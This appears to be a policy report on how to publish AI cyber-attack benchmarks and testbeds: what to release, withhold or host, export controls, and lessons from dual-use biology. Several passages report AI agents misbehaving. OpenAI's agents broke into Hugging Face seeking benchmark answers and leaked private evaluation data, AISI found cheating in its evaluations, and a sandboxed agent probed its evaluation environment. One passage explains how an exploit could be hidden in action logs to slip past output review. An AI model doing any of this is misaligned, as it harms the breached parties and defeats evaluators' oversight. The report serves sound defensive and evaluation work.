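Some scorers mainly help defenders. *Minerva* (2026) describes training models for threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. During training, programs check the models' structured answers, such as the category of an attack technique. Such answers give little direct help in breaking into a computer, so scorers like these are much safer to publish.

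Scorers are also necessary for measuring risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model on capture-the-flag challenges before OpenAI published its weights, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The trained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of cyber capability, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A large company could build private scorers for such a test, but outside researchers would often need public ones to check its conclusions.

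### Do the gains carry over to real targets?

None of these projects tested a newly trained agent against a real organisation, so the best available clue is how well training on one skill improves related skills. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 to reproduce known bugs, then tested it on that skill and on harder ones.

| Test | Skill | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known bugs | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
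| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex bugs from reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Progressing through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Developing exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The smaller model, Flash, matches Pro at reproducing known bugs but scores a third as high on ExploitGym. Practice with a scorer may therefore improve the scored skill much more than the skills an attacker needs next. We can't tell from this comparison how much of any gain came from the scorer, because Xiaomi upgraded the whole model and only 4% of its reinforcement-learning tasks were about cybersecurity.

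Real targets also make retries harder. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an agent can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker may get only one chance at the second kind. But if the victim uses ordinary software, the attacker can install a copy, practise on it with a scorer, and attack the real system only when the agent is ready.

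Many attackers could gain more by switching to a newer model than by training an old one. Happe and colleagues describe an attack agent that became many times more effective through newer models alone. Some developers try to limit this benefit to attackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from a model's training before releasing its weights, which the company says reduced the model's hacking skills.

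Another scorer for ordinary hacking challenges would probably help attackers little, because hundreds of challenges and tens of thousands of documented bugs are already public. A scorer for an unusual target could help them more, because they might find no public substitute. This could happen if the pumping-station testbed copied a real utility's plant and rewarded an agent for causing an overflow without setting off an alarm. The publisher could release the scorer with a generic plant and keep the realistic version on a server that returns only total scores.

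## Holding back exploits, solutions and logs

A scorer can report that an attack worked without showing how. Publishers can therefore release what others need to run the testbed and withhold whatever would work against software that people still use. They usually withhold exploits, reference solutions and logs of successful runs.

Suppose the pumping station's office computers run a real remote-access program, and an agent breaks into computer 7 through a flaw that nobody knew about. The scenario file and the scorer would be little help in attacking a real utility. The exploit might work against every organisation that uses the program, at least until its maker issues a fix and customers install it. The log is just as risky because it contains the exploit. The publisher could release the scenario file and scorer immediately and hold back the exploit and the log.

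### MobileCybench item by item

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of split with real software. The benchmark, released in September, tests whether agents can find flaws in 13 open-source Android apps, two of which have more than 10 million downloads. The agent acts either as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as a remote attacker with an ordinary account, and has two hours to submit one exploit. The benchmark replays the exploit on a fresh copy of the app, then runs hidden checks called probes.

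Each probe tests a rule the app should never break. For example, Home Assistant, a home-automation app, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. The probe compares the location on the server before and after the exploit runs. It contains no method for changing the location, and its author didn't need to know one. One tested agent found a method through a flaw that was new at the time and is now public.

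Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 unreported flaws. Zhang and colleagues reported them all to the apps' developers, who had confirmed 12 and fixed 7 of those by the time of the paper.

| Item | Decision | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harness that runs and scores agents | Released | A convenient way to test agents on these apps |
| 13 application environments | Released | Apps that anyone can already download |
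| 495 probes | Released | A list of goals, without methods |
| Reference pairs for 5 public flaws | Released | Details that are already public |
| Other reference pairs | Withheld until fixes ship | The location of unfixed flaws |
| Agents' exploits | Withheld | Working attacks on the tested versions |
| Run logs | Withheld | The same attacks, and the steps that led to them |

A reference pair consists of a vulnerable version of an app and a corrected one. If an exploit works on the first and fails on the second, it must have used the flaw that the correction removed. But anyone can compare the two versions to locate the flaw, so publishing the pair before the developers release the fix would reveal the flaw. After the release, the developers' own public code shows the same difference.

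Publishing the probes saves other researchers a lot of work, since Zhang and colleagues spent about 30 hours per app on them, or roughly 390 hours in total. The probes are also the most debatable item on the list to publish. They can recognise attacks their developers never thought of, so someone could use them to search automatically for new flaws in apps that people use today.

Developers can use the same probes to check which incoming reports describe a real flaw, and they need the help now that AI models can find so many. Mozilla credited one model with finding 271 flaws that it fixed in a single Firefox release, about ten times the number of security fixes it used to ship in a month. The probes probably help developers more than attackers, who can usually tell without one that an attack has succeeded.

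### Where other projects drew the line

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) withheld much more. They asked agents to exploit and repair software in five private environments, some with flaws that the researchers had reported but the developers had not yet fixed. They published anonymised results, the scripts that turn these into the paper's tables, and a list of hashes. They hid the names of the programs and even the types of weakness. By contrast, the MobileCybench paper lists how many flaws the agents found in each named app, so an attacker can see where to look.

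Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, had less to protect because they tested ordinary coding agents on XBOW, a public benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, and found no new flaws. They published the result of every attempt but only two sample logs, with the secret flags removed. They withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a large collection of attack inputs.

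*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on flaws that are already public. An agent is given a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, and all of them had fixes before the researchers included them. The researchers promised to withhold any new flaws or techniques that came to light until a fix was available or the customary 90 days had passed.

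Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) made the fullest release in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, publishing the complete dataset and the software that runs the tests. Their benchmark has 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines.

| Project | Flaws in the tasks | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCybench | Flaws for agents to discover in 13 current apps | Harness, environments, probes, 5 reference pairs | Exploits, logs, other reference pairs |
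| Heldt and colleagues | Private, some unfixed | Anonymised results, scripts, hashes | Code, exploits, patches, tests, logs |
| Dhakal and colleagues | Deliberate flaws in practice targets | Harness, prompts, all results, two logs | All other logs |
| ExploitGym | 898 tasks from public, fixed flaws | Environments, triggering inputs, descriptions | New flaws and techniques, until a fix or 90 days |
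| AgentCyberRange | In the web applications: 56 public, 36 artificial, 18 previously unknown | Complete dataset and test software | Some new flaws, until fixed |

The 18 previously unknown flaws are the riskiest part of AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues reported them to the developers and added them only after what they call a responsible disclosure process. They waited for fixes to some other flaws and then classed those as public. They do not say whether the developers had fixed all 18 before the release, so some may still have been usable against real websites.

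The benchmark's results suggest how much the dataset could help an attacker. The benchmark includes optional hints that give the address of each vulnerable page and the type of flaw. With both hints, the best agent's success rate on the web tasks rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. These rates are averages over all 110 flaws, and the effect on the 18 unfixed ones could be larger or smaller. Even so, withholding the hints for those 18 would be an easy precaution.

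Agents can also find flaws that no one planned to include. In AgentCyberRange, one agent discovered a new flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation. Liu and colleagues name the program and the kind of flaw, but they describe their reporting process only for flaws in the dataset. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. Many of these were probably old flaws in old versions, but someone has to check whether any are new. A publisher should decide before testing starts who will do this and who will report any new flaws.

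### What outsiders can no longer check

Readers can recompute the averages in Heldt and colleagues' tables but can't verify the individual scores. The researchers examined 41 checks from one task and found that 7 passed a version of the program that did not work at all. A separate check caught the broken version. Outsiders don't have the checks, so they can't look for similar gaps in the other tasks.

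Such gaps matter because the study's question, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, affects release decisions. In one experiment, defenders who changed the code won only 2 of 117 rounds. A defender had to stop the attack and keep the program working, so overly strict tests could make defenders look worse than they are. Heldt and colleagues offer controlled access to researchers who want to reproduce the work, but readers have to trust the scoring until someone accepts.

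MobileCybench is much easier to rerun. An outsider can test a new agent and count the apps in which it breaks a rule. Counting the flaws it exploits is harder, because only 5 of the 24 reference pairs are public, and without the rest an outsider often can't tell whether two exploits used the same flaw. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so many successes can come from very few flaws.

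Zhang and colleagues also edited five probes after those probes had counted towards an agent's score. They report that no edit made a probe accept more than before. Checking this properly would require the original exploits, but outsiders can at least repeat another test. In that test, the researchers submitted a do-nothing exploit for each of the 25 combinations of app and attack setting, and no probe reacted.

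ExploitGym shows why logs are important for auditing a scorer. Its program can verify the flag, but an AI judge has to decide from the log whether the agent used the assigned flaw. When two judges were compared with human verdicts, the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. That was the only judge used for Mythos Preview's runs. At that error rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, and someone would have to read the logs to find them.

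Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that their released data cannot show every network address their agents tried to contact, which many readers will want to know after the incidents of July 2026. They also recommend that future papers publish enough logs for others to analyse failures, but they include only 2 logs from 1,456 attempts. They could have listed the addresses their agents contacted in each run without publishing any attack inputs.

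Without a reference solution, nobody can be sure that a task is possible. ExploitGym has no known exploit for many of its tasks, and some of the software flaws it includes may only ever crash a program. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark's developers estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks, which would be 25% to 29% of the solvable ones. Using the 17% figure to measure the model's ability would therefore underestimate it.

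Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the benchmark. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* points out that OpenAI may have given its models impossible tasks, which would make the attempt to cheat less surprising but would not justify it.

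A publisher can reduce some of these drawbacks without releasing an exploit. If it publishes a hash of each withheld file on the day of release, researchers can later check that nobody has altered the file. It can also release logs with the attack inputs removed, which would still show when each step happened, which tools the agent used and which checks it passed. Neither measure would let an outsider rerun an attack.

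### The argument over full release

The usual argument for releasing everything is that attackers already have it. The software vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, for example, are listed in public databases and have been fixed. Liu and colleagues add that closed testing can hide a growing danger. They argue that before their benchmark, researchers had no open set of realistic networks for observing how agents progress from a first break-in to control of many machines. If only AI companies and governments can run such tests, everyone else learns about a new capability only when those organisations choose to report it.

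Anthropic also favours public benchmarks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recall that when the company announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. They argue that misjudging a model has worse consequences as models improve. They also published the harness and dataset for SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The tasks in its latest version come from past thefts, and the agents steal only simulated money.

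A benchmark built around a public flaw is more useful to an attacker than the flaw alone. Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected 403 candidate flaws in V8 and could validate only 185. An attacker who downloads the benchmark can skip that sorting and gets a target that resets after each attempt. The benchmark also contains some attack material that was not public before. Some flaws in ordinary programs had no public triggering input, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and checked the result by hand.

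An agent's exploit can also be more reliable than the public ones. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that a human expert had considered and dismissed as too complex. Reliability matters to criminals, who may get only one attempt. The flaw dates from 2023 and has a fix, but the log of that run could still be useful to an attacker because some computers will not have been updated.

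The case for release seems stronger for ExploitGym's tasks. Exploiting a flaw takes much more work than triggering it, and an attacker with a similar model could also write any missing inputs. Publishing the agents' exploits, however, would give attackers finished attacks.

The case for publishing AgentCyberRange's 18 new flaws is weaker. Without them, the web part of the benchmark would still have 92 flaws. Outsiders could study almost everything the full version allows, but would lose a test of whether agents can find flaws that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Liu and colleagues could have run that test privately and added each flaw once the software's developer had fixed it, as they did in some cases.

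Withholding solutions also protects the test, even when the solutions would not help an attacker. Publishing tasks and solutions lets others check a study but also lets later models learn or look up the answers, a tradeoff Heldt and colleagues call a "reproducibility dilemma".

### How long withholding works

Withholding an exploit protects people only until someone else produces it or most users have installed a fix. Models are shortening the time it takes someone else to produce it. Dhakal and colleagues found that an ordinary coding agent with GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 XBOW tasks in one pass for about $70, or roughly 72 cents per solved task. Anyone can therefore spend a similar amount to recreate most of the attack inputs in their withheld logs. Since the targets are practice applications, withholding those logs hindered other researchers more than it hindered attackers.

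ExploitGym's tasks are much harder, but models that anyone can download are getting better at them. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents try different routes in parallel and share what they learn. The system used GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, downloadable models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model and set-up | Time limit per task | Tasks solved |
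|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 with an ordinary coding agent | 2 hours | 4 of 898 |
| GLM-5.2 with an ordinary coding agent | 6 hours | 39 on the full benchmark |
| GLM-5.3 with an ordinary coding agent | 6 hours | 130 on the full benchmark |
| GLM-5.2 with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 8 hours | 79 of 225 attempted |
| GLM-5.3 with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 8 hours | 157 of 485 attempted |

The GLM-5.1 result dates from May 2026 and the DoGNAVY-Exploit results from November. Longer time limits explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because in May Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after its first half hour, even with six hours available. Cheng and colleagues predicted that month that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By November, GLM-5.3 with an ordinary coding agent had come fairly close to Mythos Preview's 157, though it had three times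 as long per task.

These figures overstate the danger to well-defended computers. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched the standard defences back on, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 45 of the 157 tasks it had previously solved. An exploit regenerated on a benchmark may still need difficult work before it succeeds against a real target.

Someone with MobileCybench's released harness and GLM-5.2, a free model, could probably also rediscover some of the flaws whose exploits the paper withholds. The GLM-5.2 agent found 6 of them, including 4 that all five tested agents found. Model providers' safeguards would be little obstacle. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42% of its runs, even though the researchers had Anthropic's special access for security work, but the GPT and GLM agents showed no refusals in the available logs. If any of those 6 flaws remains unfixed, withholding its exploit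 does little to protect users from someone willing to run an agent for a few hours.

Solutions can also spread because other users post them. Suppose 50 groups run the pumping-station testbed, and each has a 1% chance per month of posting a solution to a given task. The chance that nobody has posted it after m months is

P(m) = 0.99^(50m)

This gives about 61% after one month and 22% after three. A publisher can ask users not to post solutions, but a single user who ignores the request can make them public. Agents may also leak material. Heldt and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the Hugging Face incident. Withheld files therefore need secure storage, preferably on a computer that no agent under test can reach.

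Fixes can also make withholding unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues plan to release the remaining reference pairs as fixes ship, but they set no date for releasing the exploits and logs. Once most users have installed a fix, the matching exploit is much less dangerous and still useful for auditing the probes. A publisher could review each withheld file when the relevant fix ships and release it unless it contains a technique that would work on other software.

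## Hosted testbeds, vetted users and export rules

A publisher that withholds an exploit or an emulated network can still let other researchers use it. With gated access, the publisher sends a copy to people it has identified and approved. If it hosts the testbed instead, it keeps the only copy, runs the agents that researchers submit, and returns scores or filtered logs.

Hosting suits the parts of a testbed that nobody can recall after release. Happe and colleagues argue that if a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers should test it only in isolated environments and not publish it openly. For the pumping station, the university could publish the simulator and host a fuller version that adds a real controller on a laboratory bench, the attacker's executors and the unpublished exploit for computer 7. A team abroad could then test its defending agent against the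 real attack without holding the attack software.

### What can leak at each step

| Step | What the host does | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Confirms who the applicant is and why they want access | Access itself, through stolen or forgotten accounts |
| Submission | Receives the agent and inspects it | The researcher's unpublished agent, or the host's tasks |
| Execution | Runs the agent on a closed network | Facts about the host and its other users |
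| Output review | Removes attack inputs from the results | Material that the agent has hidden in its actions |
| Audit | Keeps full records of every run | Complete logs, including working attacks |

RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence and security institute, covers a similar arrangement, in which AI companies let outsiders test their models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, stolen credentials and old access rights are prominent in its findings. Evaluators may keep access they no longer need because there is no standard procedure for withdrawing it. A host can reduce this risk by making each account expire when its project ends.

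When a submitted agent uses a commercial language model, the host usually has to call the model on the vendor's servers, because vendors rarely hand over the weights. The task description and the testbed's replies then pass through those servers, and the vendor could train on them. The host can forbid such training by contract but can't easily check whether the vendor complies.

The host has to treat the agent as hostile code while it runs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the agent's tools, barriers between the sandbox and the computer it runs on, and limits on network traffic.

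The April 2026 experiment mentioned earlier showed that a sandbox can still reveal a lot. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute and an employee from ordinary configuration data. A single request also returned more than a thousand names of customised models, which the agent used to work out the order of AISI's research topics. The team tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. On a shared host, a similar list of model names could expose other researchers' unpublished work.

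Output review can miss an exploit hidden in a log of harmless actions. Suppose the host returns only the names of the agent's actions, chosen from a menu of 20. Each action can carry log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so a log of 1,000 actions can carry about 540 bytes. A dishonest researcher could write an agent that breaks into computer 7 and then encodes the exploit in the harmless actions it takes next. A total score out of 36 carries at most log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits, too little to leak anything useful in one submission. A host can therefore return detailed logs to people it trusts and only totals to everyone else.

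The host needs the full logs for audits, so that it can investigate complaints and correct scoring errors. It should store these logs as securely as any other withheld file.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, many of them public. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on from them because players post solutions online, most challenges use only Linux, and the machines usually sit on one flat network that nobody monitors. AISI instead runs many virtual machines on its own large servers, so it can include Windows, divide the network with firewalls and install unpatched software fairly safely. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks.

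AISI credits SpecterOps, a security company, with designing and building the ranges for its study of multi-step attacks, in a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The study used two ranges:

- The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that end with the theft of data from a protected database.
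- Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In both, the agent starts with access to a network that nobody defends. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A third range, Zero Energy, is harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted route for the attacker.

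| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Cooling Tower | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
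| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. Success against a weakly defended network is evidently a poor predictor of success against a hardened one.

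GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

AISI has published a paper on the first two ranges, a technical report on Zero Energy, and charts of each model's progress through the steps. It has also released much of its software, including Inspect Cyber, the framework for cyber tests that it uses to build its ranges. It does not appear to have released the ranges themselves, so an outside group can build a similar test but can't rerun the same one.

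The strongest models can now finish The Last Ones, which weakens the case for keeping it private, but the range still separates weaker models. In July, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, and AISI uses such results to estimate how far downloadable models trail closed ones. If the range were public, a developer could train its next model on it, and AISI would lose that measurement.

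### Secrecy for valid results and secrecy against misuse

Developers may keep a test private to stop models from training on it, a reason unrelated to attackers. *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of multi-stage attacks that the testing company Irregular says it keeps private so that models can't memorise the answers. To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident, turns the attacker's decisions into a tree of possible steps with their preconditions, and then constructs a new network on which an agent could follow those steps. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to deception, or meeting recordings that contain passwords.

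Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* withholds the technical details of flaws the model found, because they may still exist in systems that people use. The model found several previously unknown flaws in current, real products, including one in a widely used database, and Irregular is reporting them to the parties concerned. In a separate test, CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

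To keep a test valid, the publisher has to hide it from everyone who trains models, including honest companies, until the test is retired. To prevent misuse of a software flaw, the publisher has to hide it from attackers but tell the software's maker, and can mostly stop hiding it once users have installed a fix. A publisher should say which of these reasons applies to each withheld file, because otherwise nobody else can judge when the file should be released. Irregular could, for example, release a CyScenarioBench scenario after replacing it, provided the scenario contains no unfixed flaws.

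A private test can still have a public scoring method. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how the company rates a scenario's difficulty. Experts give each step a score for each skill it requires, such as exploit development or avoiding detection. If cᵢ is the score for skill i and n is the number of skills, then

step score = ln(Σᵢ e^(cᵢ) − (n − 1))

The hardest skill has the most effect on a step's score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2. A similar formula combines the steps, and planning across the whole operation can add as much as two points. Irregular demonstrated the method on a public MITRE scenario based on Russian espionage, which scored 5.4 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. Outsiders can check that example and use the method on their own tests, but they have to trust Irregular's scores for the private scenarios.

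### Two older shared facilities

Researchers in robotics and network security were sharing hosted testbeds long before language-model agents existed. The Robotarium, which Georgia Tech opened to outside users in 2017, runs their code on a group of small wheeled robots. A user tests a program in a free simulator, then submits it through a website. The Robotarium checks the program in simulation, runs it on the robots, and sends back data and video.

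A safety filter keeps the robots from colliding, whatever the program commands. In simplified form, let d be the distance between two robots and D the smallest safe distance, and define

h = d² − D²

The robots are safe while h is at least zero. The filter accepts only commands that keep dh/dt ≥ −γh, where the constant γ sets how strict the filter is. It replaces any other command with the nearest one that meets this condition.

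Suppose D is 0.20 metres, γ is 2 per second, and two robots 0.30 metres apart drive straight at each other at 0.15 metres a second each. Then h is 0.05 and the robots may approach each other at no more than about 0.17 metres a second, so the filter slows each one to about 0.08. The limit falls as they get closer and reaches zero when they are 0.20 metres apart.

The pumping station's host could protect its real tank in the same way, with h as the gap between the water and the rim. But a filter that prevents every overflow would also prevent the attacking agent from ever winning, so the host could count an overflow at a mark well below the rim. It should also report how often the filter intervened, so readers can tell whether the defending agent or the filter kept the water in.

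Nobody can measure how far a command is from doing harm, so no comparable formula exists for a cyberattack. DETER, a security testbed that American universities built in the early 2000s with government funding, relied on isolation and human approval instead. Researchers used its physical computers, which were normally cut off from the internet, to study worms and other attacks. Staff approved the leader of each project, who then vouched for its members. This saved work, but the identity checks were only as good as the leader's judgement.

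Some experiments needed an outside connection. In 2008 DETER's researchers proposed dividing the responsibility. The experimenter would state and enforce limits on the experiment's behaviour, such as making a worm able to infect only machines with a special marker. The testbed would add its own limits, such as a firewall, and the two sets together had to make the experiment safe. With an AI agent, safety has to depend more on the testbed's limits, because an experimenter can't guarantee what the agent will do, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed.

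The University of Southern California and Northeastern University lead SPHERE, the successor to DETER. The US National Science Foundation awarded the project $18 million in 2023. Its planned equipment includes industrial controllers and household devices as well as ordinary computers, so SPHERE could suit a project like the pumping station.

### Export rules

A host or publisher with foreign users may need an export licence. The rules can cover emails and downloads as well as shipments, and they are often more lenient on open publication than on sharing with a few approved people.

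| Rules | What they can cover | Main relief for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Tools that generate, control or deliver intrusion software | Public material; exchanges about flaws and incidents |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | The same tools, plus some unlisted surveillance products | Public material; the same exchanges |
| US Export Administration Regulations | The same tools | Published material; a licence exception |
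| Missile Technology Control Regime | Software made to simulate large missiles and drones | Public material |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which goods to control. Each country has to put the agreed list into its own law. In 2013 members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The list covers equipment and software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and some of the know-how for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. An executor framework is therefore more likely to need a licence than a single exploit.

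Researchers objected that the controls would obstruct ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad. Happe and colleagues recount that the United States declined to adopt the original wording after researchers, bug-bounty platforms and major vendors protested. In 2017 members exempted know-how exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The exemption would help the pumping station's researchers tell a foreign software maker about the flaw on computer 7. It would probably not cover sending the attack executors to a foreign university for a benchmark.

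The EU regulation makes the Wassenaar list binding in member states. It also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted products that enable covert surveillance, if the buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights abuses. The United States adopted the intrusion controls in 2022 with a licence exception that allows many cybersecurity exports. The exception has tighter terms for some governments and doesn't apply if the exporter knows someone will use the software on systems without their owners' permission.

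All these regimes largely exempt public material ("published" in American law), which roughly means material that anyone can obtain and pass on. The exemption will probably apply if the university posts the pumping station's attack software on an open website, but probably not if it sends the software only to vetted researchers and forbids them to share it. In that case, the university may need a licence for recipients abroad. The law can therefore penalise the more cautious choice. Hosting avoids much of this problem because the software stays on the host's server. American regulators have advised in the past that running software on a provider's server, without receiving the code, is not an export. Detailed logs could still contain controlled know-how.

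The missile rules matter for vehicle simulators because they cover software specially designed for modelling rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, or their main parts. Simulators for small quadcopters and general physics engines fall well outside this description, even though a missile engineer could use a physics engine. American arms regulations treat some missile software separately, with different rules on publication. Governments revise all these lists often, so a publisher should check the current edition before sending anything restricted abroad.

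### The price of relying on a host

Whoever hosts a testbed has power over who can do research. A well-known laboratory will pass an identity check more easily than an independent researcher or a student in a country under sanctions. Companies also sell hosted tests. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, and Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes a range from Hack The Box that evaluates agents and people side by side. Model fees are a small part of the expense. A long run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the cost is probably in building the range and paying people to run it, and a host that admits many users can spread that cost across them.

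Users also depend on the host staying open. A doctoral student running experiments on a shared host could lose two months to a pause like the one at AISI after the July incident, or lose everything if the host's funding ended.

The host may also depend on its users. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. That gives it a reason to avoid offending them. AISI has published results that embarrassed developers, and this is some evidence of independence, but outsiders would have more reason for confidence if they could rerun the tests.

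The largest scientific drawback of private ranges is that outsiders cannot replicate the results. They cannot, for example, rerun Zero Energy without the set-up error to see how much the head start mattered. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and readers need the logs to judge how much cheating affected a particular score. The open ranges of Liu and colleagues avoid these problems, but any developer can train on them. Using both kinds helps detect such training, because a model that does far better on an open range than on a private one of similar difficulty may have been trained on the open one.

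The pumping station's publisher could follow the Robotarium and give the public simulator and the hosted version the same list of actions. Researchers could do most of their work on their own computers and use the hosted version only for final tests. The publisher could also deposit a complete copy of the hosted version with a second institution, which could rerun disputed results and take over if the first host closed. However, a thief could then steal the hosted version from either institution.

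## What dual-use biology publishing shows

Biologists have been deciding what to leave out of publications for longer than testbed developers have, and they have tried several of the same measures, including redacting details, withholding a file and restricting access. They call research "dual-use" when someone could also use its results to cause harm. Four cases since 2011 show who made these decisions and how well they held up.

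### H5N1 influenza, 2011–2012

The H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both teams, sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

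The board had no legal power over the papers, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments before publishing. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous because the members thought the benefits too small to justify the risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that certain authorised researchers would still receive the full details.

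Nobody had a system for sharing the details only with qualified readers. Somebody would have had to decide which flu laboratories and health agencies qualified, and then keep hundreds of readers from passing the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no such system could be ready in time, and preferred to delay publication and then publish in full. Export rules, which favour open publication, were another obstacle to private sharing. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised manuscript to *Science*.

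In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, which now made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers were out by the end of June. Fouchier had already announced the main result at a conference in September 2011, so redaction could have hidden only the details.

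American officials then began reviewing proposals before the work started. In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding experiments like these. One required that researchers expect to share the results broadly, which ruled out projects whose findings would have to stay secret. Another required that the altered virus could also arise in nature. Epstein considers that condition the most important, since there is little benefit in preparing for a disease that only a laboratory is likely to produce.

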